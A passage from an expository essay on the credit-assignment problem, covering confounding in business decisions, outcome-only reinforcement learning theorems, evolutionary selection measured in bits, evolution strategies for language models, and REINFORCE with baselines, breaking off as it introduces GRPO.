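A business's success rarely depends on a parity, but its decisions often interact in milder ways. A shop with low prices needs low costs, while a luxury shop needs good service. If many shops combined prices and service at random, low prices might seem to make no difference on average, even though some shops needed them and others failed because of them.

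### Decisions that nobody randomised

Real firms do not toss coins, and without them a comparison can go wrong in a way that more data will not fix. Suppose that half of all firms are well funded and 70% of those survive, compared with 30% of the others. The choice of accountant makes no difference, but 80% of the well-funded firms hire the expensive one and only 20% of the others do. The survival rate is then

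- with the expensive accountant, 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%
- with the cheap accountant, 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%.

Hiring the expensive accountant appears to add 24 points but has no effect. Funding affects both the decision and the outcome, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. Statisticians call this confounding. The false effect would look convincing with about 70 firms in each group and certain with a million.

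If the observer has a record of each firm's funding, they can compare firms with similar funding. Among well-funded firms, 70% survive with either accountant. But this works only for recorded causes, and nobody measures a founder's good judgement. The comparison also fails when two decisions always go together. If every firm that moves to the capital also pays higher wages, the observer can't tell which decision causes bankruptcies, however many firms fail.

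In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen blames self-selection and regression to the mean, among other things, for the poor record of traditional medicine. People tend to take a remedy when they feel worst, and many would have felt better the next week anyway. A firm that calls in consultants after its worst year is likely to have a better one whatever they advise. The same caution applies to studying survivors. Good decisions are more common among them on average, but so is anything that happens to accompany good decisions, such as an expensive accountant.

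A computer program can avoid much of this by making its choices at random, since no hidden cause can then influence them. But its policy usually depends on the situation. A program that runs a simulated firm may cut costs drastically only when the firm is in trouble, so drastic cuts will be correlated with bankruptcy even if they make it less likely. The program therefore has to compare different decisions made in the same situation, which it can do only if it sometimes makes each of them there.

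### Theorems for decisions made in sequence

The calculations so far treat the decisions in a run as a fixed list, but in most runs an early decision changes the situations in which the learner makes later ones. Several theorems give the number of runs a learner needs in that setting. Most guarantee a policy whose average result is within ε of the best possible. The number of runs needed depends on the horizon H, which is the number of steps in a run. It grows as a fixed power of H, such as H², in the most favourable results and exponentially in the least favourable, where it may double with every additional step.

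Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assume that each combination of situation and decision has its own hidden reward, and that the learner sees only the total at the end of the run. A household electricity meter also shows only a total. If the family uses different appliances on different days, each day's reading gives an equation, and enough equations determine how much electricity each appliance uses. The learner knows which situations and decisions occurred in each run, so it can estimate the hidden rewards with least squares, the standard method of fitting an equation to noisy data.

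The learner in this model also has to choose what to try. Efroni and colleagues measure its regret, the total shortfall of its results against those of the best policy. They prove that regret over K runs grows no faster than √K multiplied by powers of the horizon and of the numbers of situations and options. The bound on the average shortfall per run therefore halves each time the number of runs quadruples. They warn that a plain policy gradient, which doesn't estimate the hidden rewards, can need exponentially many runs when good results are hard to find by chance. They suspect that a bonus for exploring would prevent this, but don't prove it.

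A total still contains more information than a pass or a fail. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the learner only a 0 or a 1 at the end of each run. In its model, the learner can see a list of numerical features for each run, but has to estimate the fixed weight of each feature. The weighted sum of the features is a score z, and the run succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

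This formula can make the best decision depend on the whole history of the run. An additional point changes the chance of success a lot when the score is near zero, but hardly at all when the score is very high or very low. A learner that is far behind may therefore do best to gamble, as a losing football team does in the last minutes of a game.

Chatterji and colleagues again prove a bound on regret that grows with the square root of the number of runs and with powers of the horizon and of the numbers of situations and options. The bound also contains a number κ, the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) for any run possible under the model, where p is that run's chance of success. This expression is 4 for a run with an even chance of success and about a million for a run that succeeds once in a million tries. The number of runs needed for the guarantee rises in proportion to κ, so it can be enormous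 if some runs are almost certain to fail, even when the bound otherwise looks moderate.

The model also assumes that the learner has the right features. A parity fits the model only if it is already one of the features, and finding that feature is the hard part. Chatterji and colleagues do not guarantee that a computer can find the next policy in a reasonable time with their most general method. They offer an efficient version under further assumptions, including that each step contributes separately to the score.

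Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, drop the requirement that rewards follow a particular formula. Their learner has a set of candidate descriptions of the rewards and a set of candidate forecasts of how well a run will end from each point. It needs a number of runs of the order of

C × H³ / ε²

multiplied by a factor for the size and variety of the candidate sets. Halving the permitted shortfall takes four times as many runs, and doubling the horizon takes eight times as many. The authors put the cost of seeing only the outcome at roughly one factor of H, compared with a similar method that sees a reward at every step.

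C measures how much the possible policies differ in the situations they reach and the decisions they make there. If a run has 50 possible situations at each step and four options in each, C is at most 200. If each situation includes everything that has happened so far, C can be as large as the number of possible histories, which is about a billion after 30 yes-or-no decisions.

For a parity of 30 decisions, C can be large or small depending on what the learner stores. If it stores only the full list of decisions, C is enormous. If it tracks whether the number of "yes" decisions so far is odd or even, each step has only two situations and C is at most 4. How quickly a learner can assign credit therefore depends partly on how it describes the situation.

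The theorem also requires the result to be a sum of rewards for individual steps, although the learner never sees these rewards and all but the last may be zero. The candidates must include the true rewards and the best possible forecasts, at least approximately. A further condition, completeness, requires a set of candidates that includes the result of revising any forecast by one step. Chen and colleagues show that they can drop completeness when each decision leads to a single predictable next situation.

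Chen and colleagues' method chooses the most favourable forecasts that still fit the past outcomes reasonably well, then tests the policy those forecasts recommend. It follows the new policy for one step in one run, two steps in the next, and so on up to H, and it finishes each run with a fixed reference policy. It fits the rewards and the forecasts together. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that fits the rewards first and then relies on them can get stuck in runs from which it learns nothing, and in the worst case it never finds a good policy. Their own method requires a calculation that is impractical in general, so the theorem shows that enough outcomes contain the information needed to find a good policy, but not that a computer can find it quickly.

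Chen and colleagues also prove that outcomes can be far less useful than rewards at each step, even in a run of only two steps. In their example, the learner already knows how each decision leads to the next situation, but the rewards depend on d unknown numbers (this d is unrelated to the effect size above). The learner needs about d²/ε² runs if it sees a separate reward for each step, but if it sees only the outcome, it needs a number that grows exponentially with d even to come within 0.1 of the best policy. The proof shows that the task is as hard as a known search problem in which almost every option gives the same result and only those close to one hidden direction do better.

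The two results are compatible because a small C guarantees that the learner can sample everything that matters, whereas in the two-step example, a learner that sees each reward separately succeeds by using the rewards' mathematical form to rule out options it has never tried. Adding the two rewards together removes that advantage. Learning can therefore be hard with only two decisions if each has a vast number of options.

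### Learning from a record of past runs

So far, the learner has chosen its own runs. In offline learning, it has only a record of past runs, such as a file of old company histories. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study this setting in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. Their method estimates the hidden reward for each step by fitting these rewards to the recorded totals, then passes the estimates to any standard method that needs a reward at every step. They prove that, if the record covers the relevant situations and decisions well enough, learning from outcomes alone is no worse than learning from rewards at each step, apart from factors that are powers of H.

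Jia and colleagues prove that past runs cover a new policy "well enough" if they cover its individual steps. Suppose that past runs had 20 steps with two options at each, that the firms chose at random, and that the observer wants to evaluate a policy that always takes the first option. The firms took that option half the time at each step, so the new policy takes it only twice as often as they did. But they took it at all 20 steps in only about one run in a million, so a method that needed complete runs like the new policy's would have almost no data.

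This is surprising because errors in the estimated rewards could cancel out. If the observer overestimated the reward for an early step and underestimated a later one by the same amount, the totals would still fit. Such errors are harmless in the recorded runs but could mislead the observer about a new combination of steps. The proof rules this out by using situations that many runs pass through.

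For example, suppose ten different early histories lead to the same situation, ten different continuations follow it, and the record contains all 100 combinations. If the estimated total is right for every combination, any error must be the same in all ten early histories, and all ten continuations must have the opposite error. The errors then cancel in any combination a new policy could produce. This argument works only if what happens after the shared situation does not depend on how the run reached it.

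Jia and colleagues conclude that when learners do better with feedback on each step, the likely reason is a weakness in the methods for learning from outcomes. Their theorem supports this conclusion less well for language models. A language model writes text one token at a time, and its situation at each point is everything it has written so far, so two runs that have diverged never return to a shared situation. Jia and colleagues note in their analysis of one method for training language models that coverage of individual steps in this case amounts to coverage of complete runs.

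Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more precisely how many more runs an observer needs when it sees only outcomes. In their setting, each step contributes between 0 and 1, so a run of H steps can score up to H. With good coverage, the observer needs about H⁴/ε² runs, and no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. When the observer sees the reward at each step, the corresponding minimum is H³/ε². The extra factor of H appears even when the observer knows exactly where each decision leads and has only two options at each step, so it must come from combining H rewards into one number.

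These formulas use different scales. If Ren and Xie's scores are divided by H, so that they run from 0 to 1 like a pass rate, H⁴ becomes H². The number of runs also grew with the square of the number of decisions in the earlier example, where each of 100 decisions could add at most one percentage point to the chance of survival.

Chen, Jia and Ren, each with colleagues, extend their results to learners that are told only which of two runs was better. Under a standard model of how these comparisons relate to the hidden rewards, the number of runs needed grows with the horizon in much the same way, although the constants can be large.

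Many tasks don't fit the assumption that the rewards for individual steps add up. For example, a single false step invalidates a proof. Ren and Xie also study runs that succeed only if every step succeeds, and they prove that an observer may then need about 2ᴴ recorded runs for H steps, or about a billion for 30 steps. This holds even if each decision has a predictable result and the recorded runs take the right option at each step about half the time. Almost every run still contains at least one mistake and therefore fails. With feedback on each step, the observer could learn the right option at all 30 from a handful of runs.

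Ren and Xie identify rules between these extremes that still let an observer learn efficiently. Under these rules, two different sets of step rewards must produce noticeably different outcomes, and that difference must persist when the observer uses the rewards to forecast results from earlier steps. The observer must also know the rule that combines the steps.

The exponential result depends on the policy that produced the record. A policy that chose correctly half the time at each of the 30 steps would succeed in about one run in a billion, while one that chose correctly 99% of the time would succeed in 74% of runs. With the second policy, each possible mistake would occur in about one run in a hundred. Every run containing that mistake would fail, compared with about a quarter of the other runs, so a few thousand runs would be enough to identify all 30 mistakes.

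## Selection: copying what survives

Selection, unlike a decision-by-decision comparison of firms, doesn't require a record of what each firm decided. If firms differ, the better ones survive more often, and new firms copy the survivors, good decisions become more common even though nobody knows which decisions they are. This is the brute comparison that Branwen says remains when nobody can trace a result to its causes.

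Suppose one firm in 1,000 has a good way of choosing accountants, which gives it a 60% chance of surviving each decade, while the others have a 40% chance. Newcomers replace the failed firms by copying survivors at random. The ratio of good firms to bad ones then grows by a factor of 1.5 every decade. The good method reaches half the industry after about 17 decades, by which time nearly 10,000 firms have gone bankrupt for every 1,000 in the industry. Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* cites Cosma Shalizi's observation that selection follows the same arithmetic as Bayesian statistics. An observer who sees a firm survive a decade should also multiply the odds that it has the good method by 1.5.

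### Why firms don't evolve

Branwen lists three requirements for evolution: variation, selection and replication. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, shows how they combine. Let z be a firm's chance of surviving and w the number of firms that continue from it, including itself. If the total number of firms stays constant, the average of z changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

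The first term, selection, depends on how strongly a high z is associated with leaving successors, and is zero if all firms are alike. The second is the average change in z between a firm and its successors. Suppose the average chance of survival is 50% and half the firms fail. The survivors average 55%, and each gains one imitator. Selection contributes 5 points, so with perfect copying the new average is 55%. If the imitators acquire only a fifth of the survivors' 5-point advantage, they average 51% and the industry averages 53%. If the survivors also lose their advantage as they age, the gain can disappear.

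Copying has to be very accurate when success depends on a long list of practices. An imitator with a 99% chance of copying each of 1,000 practices correctly makes ten mistakes on average, and only about one such imitator in 23,000 makes none.

Branwen argues that corporations vary and face selection, but cannot replicate. A bacterium divides into near-perfect copies, whereas a corporation that spins off a division may produce something quite unlike itself, and a company it buys keeps its own character. If corporations could replicate, he writes, the descendants of the most efficient firm of 50 years ago would by now have taken over every industry. But large differences in efficiency persist, and successful firms struggle even to preserve their own culture as they grow. He makes a similar argument about whole cultures, which rarely die out and whose practices change quickly, so any selection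 among them may only remove new errors as fast as they appear.

Economists have given a more favourable account of copying. In "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950), Armen Alchian argued that markets select firms by the profits they actually make, whether those profits came from foresight or luck. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. He thought imperfect imitation could even help, because a firm that copies a rival badly sometimes finds something better by accident.

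In Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), firms copy routines, which are regular ways of doing things such as setting prices or running a production line. A firm that opens a second plant can use the first as a template and move experienced staff to the new one. A rival has a harder time copying the routine because much of the knowledge is in the employees' habits and nobody has written it down.

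Their account answers part of Branwen's argument, since a routine can spread through an industry even if no firm reproduces as a whole. A shop can copy one competitor's bookkeeping and another's layout. Branwen also leaves the easiest things to copy out of his evidence. He says the average corporation is little more efficient than its counterpart 50 years ago "if we exclude any gains from new technologies", but adopting a rival's machine or software is a form of copying. His argument is stronger for management and culture, where the persistent gaps between firms suggest imitation is slow and unreliable.

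### How recombination separates good variants from bad ones

Even perfect copying passes on everything a survivor has, including its faults. If the firm with the good accountant also has a bad lease, firms that copy it whole acquire both. In organisms that reproduce without sex, a helpful mutation stays with whatever harmful ones were already in the same genome. Two helpful mutations in different lineages also compete, and one usually disappears unless it arises again in the lineage that has the other.

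In sexual reproduction, recombination gives a child some variants from each parent. After a few generations, copies of the helpful mutation are in many different genomes, some good and some bad. Its carriers do better on average, so it spreads, while the harmful variants it first arrived with decline separately. Recombination does roughly what random assignment does in a factorial experiment, where the effects of all the other decisions cancel out, but nobody has to keep records or calculate an average.

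Recombination helps only if variants have effects of their own. When success depends on particular combinations, recombination can break them up. In the earlier example, two departments had to choose the same software. If one surviving firm uses system A in both departments and another uses system B in both, a firm that copies one department from each will fail.

### How many bits a generation adds

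Biologists have measured selection in bits since Motoo Kimura's work in 1961, according to *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory*. One simple method calculates the bits from the proportion of each generation that fails to reproduce. In an example from the online essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, two parents have 16 children, only two of whom reproduce. This reduces the possibilities by a factor of eight, or three bits. Eliminating half of each generation would provide one bit, however large the population.

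In an online comment, Goetz arrived at a much larger number. Learning which of two groups of organisms is fitter on average gives one bit, but learning whether each of n organisms belongs to the fitter half gives about n bits. For 100 organisms, there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose the fitter half, so identifying the right one takes about 96 bits.

Both counts are correct, but neither measures how much the species retains. David MacKay addressed this in chapter 19 of his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a genome has G sites, each either right or wrong, and an organism's fitness is the number of right ones. The population doubles in each generation, and the fitter half survives.

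Without recombination, all new variation comes from mutation. Once a genome is mostly right, a random mutation usually does harm, so the best mutation rate is low and the offspring differ little from one another. Selection therefore gains the population only roughly one bit per generation. With recombination, fitness varies much more. If half of a genome's G sites are right and the sites are well mixed, the standard deviation of fitness is ½√G. Keeping the fitter half of the population raises average fitness by a fixed fraction of that, so the gain per generation is of the order of √G.

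For G = 10,000, MacKay's formulas imply that a population of random genomes needs about 10,000 generations to get every site right without recombination, and about 250 with it. The average gain is therefore 1 bit per generation without recombination and about 40 with it.

These figures assume that every site contributes separately to fitness, the same genome remains the best throughout, luck plays no part in who survives, and the population is large enough not to lose good variants by accident. In real organisms, genes interact and luck matters a great deal, so √G describes what recombination can achieve in a good case rather than a measured rate.

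Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. They define information by comparing what evolution produces with selection to what it would produce without it. If ψ(u) and φ(u) are the probabilities of a result u in the two cases, the information in bits is

D = Σ ψ(u) log₂(ψ(u) / φ(u))

For example, DNA has four possible letters at each site, so selection that always produces one particular letter at n sites has accumulated 2n bits. The information gained in one generation is at most

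k × N × C

where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction, or 2 if selection affects the choice of both parents. C is the cost of selection, which measures how unequally organisms reproduce. If half of them leave twice their share of offspring and the rest leave none, C is one bit. The limit for an asexual population is then N bits per generation, about the same as Goetz's count.

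Strong selection falls far short of that limit. Suppose that a new variant appears in one of 100 organisms. Without selection, it has a 1% chance of eventually spreading to all of them. A breeder can make this certain by letting only the carrier reproduce, which gives C = log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. The limit is 100 times C, but the population gains only 6.6 bits, because all 100 births favour the same variant when one would have been enough to determine the outcome. Hledík and colleagues show that weak selection, which slightly favours the variant over many generations, can gain up to N bits for each bit of C.

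Weak selection can also preserve a lot of information in total when many sites each contribute a little. In one simulation with recombination, each of 40 organisms had 1,000 sites, and each correct site raised fitness by 1%. Selection maintained only about 0.09 bits per site against mutation, but 88 bits altogether. In similar simulations without recombination, populations maintained less information for the same amount of selection.

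Hledík and colleagues calculate that, under ideal conditions, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations, at 600 bits per generation. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

### One result for every individual

Given these counts, one could object to comparing evolution with the bankrupt firm on the grounds that every individual produces a separate result, so evolution never has the one-bit problem.

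That is correct about the number of results. An industry of 1,000 firms produces up to 1,000 bits each time its members succeed or fail. But each result covers everything that one firm did, so it is no easier to attribute to particular decisions. A computer program that attempts a task 1,000 times also gets 1,000 results. Evolution has an advantage over a single firm because it continues after a failure, and any learner that can try again has the same advantage.

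Evolution does have an advantage, because rivals compete under similar conditions. If a drought halves every plant's seeds, the best plants still leave the most offspring. A firm that fails in a recession has no such comparison to learn from.

Evolution, however, uses its results wastefully. Information from the failure of organisms that left no descendants remains only as a change in how common each variant is. In MacKay's model without recombination, even a population of a million gains only about one bit per generation. Evolution does have far more feedback than one firm, but how much it can use depends on how it combines the results.

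### Evolution strategies

A computer can copy a neural network exactly, so the requirement that defeats firms costs it almost nothing. Evolution strategies are a family of methods, dating from the 1960s and 1970s, that use this to train a network without tracing any of its decisions. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use a simple version. The network has parameters θ, and each round has four steps:

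1. Make N copies of the network and add small random changes, σεₙ, to all the parameters of each. The list εₙ contains one random number per parameter, and σ sets the size of the changes.
2. Run every copy on the task and record its score Rₙ.
3. Convert the scores to Zₙ by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, so that above-average copies have positive scores and the others negative ones.
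4. Move the original parameters towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly:

θ ← θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙεₙ

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The program then discards the copies and starts again from the new θ.

Suppose a network has two parameters and four copies of it receive the changes (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) and (−1, −1). The first two copies succeed and the last two fail, so their Z scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Weighted by these scores, the changes average (1, 0). The first parameter rises and the second stays the same, even though every copy changed both parameters and received only a pass or a fail.

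This method combines all the copies into the next network rather than keeping any one of them. Changes from failed copies count in the opposite direction. Combining the copies gives some of the benefit of recombination, because helpful changes from different copies can end up in the same network.

The formula also doesn't include individual decisions, so the calculation is the same whether a copy makes ten or ten million before it gets its score. The difficulty depends on the number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 theoretical analysis by Anirudh Vemula and others, in which the number of trials needed grew with the square of the number of parameters when searching through parameters, and with the fourth power of the length of the run when varying individual decisions. On that analysis, evolution strategies suit long runs and small networks.

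Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, explain what the average estimates. Let J be the expected score of a randomly changed copy. Its gradient is

∇J = (1/σ) × E[ε × R(θ + σε)]

This works even if R can only be 0 or 1, because averaging over many random changes turns a score that jumps into one that varies smoothly. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, for a network with d parameters, σ must shrink faster than 1/√d for the update to approach the ordinary gradient of the score. This is because small changes to many parameters add up to a large change, of length about σ√d. If σ is too large, the update can grow without limit as networks get bigger.

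In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI revived the method for deep learning by training networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Each processor could recreate the others' random changes from a shared list of seeds, so the processors had to exchange only scores. Sarkar and colleagues later gave the maximum population as 1,440, while Qiu and colleagues gave it as 10,000, perhaps because one figure counts processors and the other counts runs per update. According to *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, policy gradients needed between a third and a tenth as many samples in the same comparison, and the gap was wider on harder problems.

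### Evolution strategies for large language models

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, after researchers had assumed for several years that it could not work on models with billions of parameters. They changed every parameter at once and used a population of only 30 copies. The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each copy always chose its most likely next token, so any difference between copies came from their parameters. They compared the method with PPO and GRPO, two widely used policy gradient methods, and gave every method the same number of training examples.

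| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Across seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 18 for PPO and 21 for GRPO. In a second experiment, which rewarded a model for short answers, the results of evolution strategies also varied much less between repeated runs. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because the method makes one random change before the run starts, whereas a policy gradient adds randomness at every token.

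Surprisingly, 30 copies are enough. If every parameter mattered separately, 30 random directions would give almost no information about the best direction among billions. Qiu and colleagues suspect that a pretrained model can improve by moving in a fairly small number of directions, but they did not test this. That idea would fit the earlier finding that the number of runs needed depends on how many decisions matter. Each score also contains more than one bit, because each copy answers many questions before the program ranks it.

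Sarkar and colleagues took the opposite approach and made very large populations affordable. The main obstacle is that every copy normally needs its own full set of random changes. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the changes to each m × n matrix of parameters from two much narrower matrices, A and B:

E = (1/√r) × ABᵀ

A has m rows, B has n rows, and both have r columns. With r = 1, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All the copies can share the main calculation, which uses the original matrix, and each adds only a small correction. Training ran about a hundred times faster for models with a billion parameters. The sum of many copies' changes is much less restricted than any single copy's change.

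The restriction reduces accuracy only slightly. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the simplest version adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at a width of 4,096, when the score responds roughly linearly to small changes. EGGROLL tests each random change twice, once in each direction, and they also tried a version that tests each change only once. With the same training time, the single-test version did better in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none, on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

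On Countdown, EGGROLL brought a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 35% accuracy, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. The model was from the RWKV family, which uses little memory for each run, so EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. On Qwen models, which have the more common Transformer design, Sarkar and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally. The large lead that Qiu and colleagues reported may therefore depend partly on their task and on how well they tuned the policy gradients.

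Evolution strategies score a whole copy, so the score can be anything measurable about that copy's behaviour. One example is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Sarkar and colleagues trained models directly on pass@k, and *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) uses it to compare models trained by evolution strategies with those trained by reinforcement learning.

Training a model from scratch takes far more copies than improving a pretrained one. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with populations ranging from 2 to 1,048,576. A population of 2 did much worse than the larger ones on the same data. The largest reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, slightly better than the 3.58 of a Transformer of similar dimensions trained with ordinary gradients, but it used about 180 times as much processor time.

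## Crediting every decision with the final result

Evolution strategies score a network as a whole, without using its individual decisions. A policy gradient also uses the decision the policy made in each situation and how likely that decision was. It still credits or blames all the decisions alike for the result, whether or not they affected it.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* quotes an example from Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who trained a network to play the video game Pong. For each frame, the network receives the screen image and moves its paddle up or down. It plays 100 games of 200 frames each, making 20,000 decisions, and wins 12 games and loses 88. Training then makes all 2,400 decisions from the winning games slightly more likely and all 17,600 from the losing games slightly less likely. The process repeats with another 100 games.

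This gives many moves the wrong credit. If the network returns the ball correctly at frame 50 but misses it at frame 150, the method discourages both the good return and the miss. Karpathy argues that a good return makes winning more likely, so over thousands of games the method encourages it more than it discourages it.

When a player loses 88% of its games, even its good moves occur mostly in games it loses. It can still learn to prefer them, because learning depends on how a move's average result compares with the alternative's. Suppose the network is equally likely to move up or down at some point, and it wins 14% of games after moving up and 10% after moving down. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the average label is −0.72 for moving up and −0.80 for moving down. The method discourages both moves, but moving down more. Because the two probabilities must add up to 1, the probability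 of moving up rises.

### Why the update is right on average

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this family of methods REINFORCE and proved that the average update points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. The proof covers runs with a single reward at the end.

The main steps are short. Let θ be the policy's parameters, P(τ) the probability that the policy produces a particular run τ, and R(τ) the reward for that run. The pass rate is then

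J = Σ P(τ) R(τ)

where the sum is over all possible runs. The derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P, so ∇P = P ∇log P. This gives

∇J = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[R ∇log P(τ)]

A sum over every possible run has become an average over runs, which the learner can estimate by trying the task. P(τ) is itself a long product. It multiplies the probability of each decision by the probability of each response from the surroundings, such as where the ball goes next. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the responses drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. What remains is

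∇J = E[R × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to decision aₜ in situation sₜ. Each term in the sum is the direction that would make one decision more likely.

The learner therefore doesn't need to know how the game works. It only has to calculate how its parameters affect the probabilities of its own decisions. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients in a neural network, does this exactly. The method can thus determine how each parameter influenced each decision, which evolution strategies cannot do, but it does not determine which decisions led to the result.

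This method also needs very little record-keeping. Williams points out that the learner can keep one running total for each parameter, add the direction for each decision as it happens, and multiply the total by the reward at the end, without storing the decisions themselves. The bankrupt firm's lack of records would be less of an obstacle if it had kept such totals while it was still trading. But to keep them, it would have needed to know how likely it was to make each choice, which no firm knows.

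### How the noise grows with the length of a run

An update can be right on average and wrong in most individual runs. Suppose a run consists of T yes-or-no decisions and only the first one matters. The run succeeds with probability 0.8 if the first answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no. The policy tosses a fair coin for every decision, and each decision has a parameter of its own. For a choice of this kind, Williams's rule changes the parameter in proportion to

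(R − b) × (y − p)

where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, p is the probability of yes, and b is the baseline. With p and b both at 0.5, each bracket is either +0.5 or −0.5. Every decision, relevant or not, therefore gets +0.25 or −0.25 in every run.

For the first decision, the sign is right 80% of the time, so the average update is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15. For every other decision, the two signs are equally common, so the average update is zero. Averaging therefore isolates the decision that matters without a separate step to identify it.

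The averages take time to emerge. After n runs, the average update for an irrelevant decision typically still differs from zero by about 0.25/√n. The T − 1 irrelevant decisions together produce noise of size

0.25 × √((T − 1)/n)

and this falls to 0.15, the size of the signal, after about 2.8(T − 1) runs. That is about 550 runs for 200 decisions and 2.8 million for a million decisions.

The noise is harmful because a neural network uses the same parameters for many decisions. In this example, if each decision had its own parameter, the irrelevant parameters would drift without affecting the result, and the learner would find the correct first decision equally fast however long the run was. If one parameter instead controlled the probability of yes in all T decisions, its update would be the sum of the individual updates, with a signal of 0.15 plus the full noise from the irrelevant decisions.

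Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) reach the same conclusion for policies in general in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. When no single decision has much influence on the result, the variance of a plain policy gradient grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps. Williams had already seen the consequence in early experiments, where REINFORCE was usually slow and the version for long runs especially so. He thought that version was especially slow because it spread credit or blame evenly over everything that had happened.

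Noise can also leave the learner permanently stuck with a bad choice after an unlucky series of runs. As the policy gives one option a higher probability, it tries the others less often, and once it stops trying them, the updates stop too. Williams compares this to a random walk that drifts towards one end of a corridor with a trap at each end. The walk usually ends in the trap it drifts towards, but it always has some chance of ending in the other.

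### Baselines

The learner can subtract any constant b from the reward without changing the average update. The probabilities of all runs add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so

E[b ∇log P(τ)] = b ∇Σ P(τ) = b ∇1 = 0

The same holds if b varies, as long as it doesn't depend on the decision that the method is crediting.

A learner can even do without a baseline. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski imagines owners who don't know whether the 100,000 their company earned in a quarter is good. They can still give the chief executive a fraction of the earnings. This sometimes rewards a bad decision, but over many quarters better decisions bring larger bonuses.

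Subtracting a baseline reduces the number of runs the learner needs to average out the noise. If b is zero in the example with T decisions, a failed run changes nothing and a successful one moves every parameter up or down by 0.5. The average update for the first decision is still 0.15, but the variance of the noise doubles, so the learner needs 5.6(T − 1) runs instead of 2.8(T − 1) for the signal to match the noise. In general, a baseline equal to the pass rate removes that same fraction of the noise variance. It removes 90% for a policy that succeeds nine times in ten, but only 1% for a policy that succeeds once in a hundred.

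The Pong player won 12 games out of 100. With a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and a baseline of 0.12, each decision in a winning game scores 0.88 and each decision in a losing game scores −0.12. The 2,400 positive scores add up to 2,112 and the 17,600 negative scores add up to −2,112, so the total is zero.

Williams suggested using a running average of recent rewards as a baseline. He had no theory of which baseline was best, but his experiments convinced him that a good one could greatly speed up learning. A baseline can also depend on the situation, and it is then a forecast of how the run will end.

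The program that Karpathy published for Pong also subtracts an average, but it departs from his simple explanation by giving earlier decisions less credit. Credit shrinks by 1% for each frame between a decision and the end of the game, which here means a single point, so a decision made 100 frames before the end gets 37% of the full credit. This discounting reduces noise because old decisions contribute less. Salimans and colleagues consider it critical to the success of policy gradients on Atari games, but warn that it biases the update when decisions have lasting effects. For example, if a firm discounted by 1% a day, a lease signed two years before its bankruptcy would get less than a thousandth of the blame given to the last day's decisions, even though most of those came too late to matter.

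Karpathy's network had about 1.28 million parameters. It played roughly 200,000 games over three nights on a laptop and ended up slightly better than the game's built-in opponent. Win-or-lose results from that many games carry at most 200,000 bits of information, or 25 kilobytes.

### Scoring attempts against one another

Language models answer questions of very different difficulty, so a single baseline for all of them works badly. A pass is more surprising on a hard question than on an easy one. PPO deals with this by training a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the reward for each question.

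GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, avoids the second network. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, explains it in a book about training language models on one or a few processors. The model attempts each question several times, and each attempt gets the score

A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

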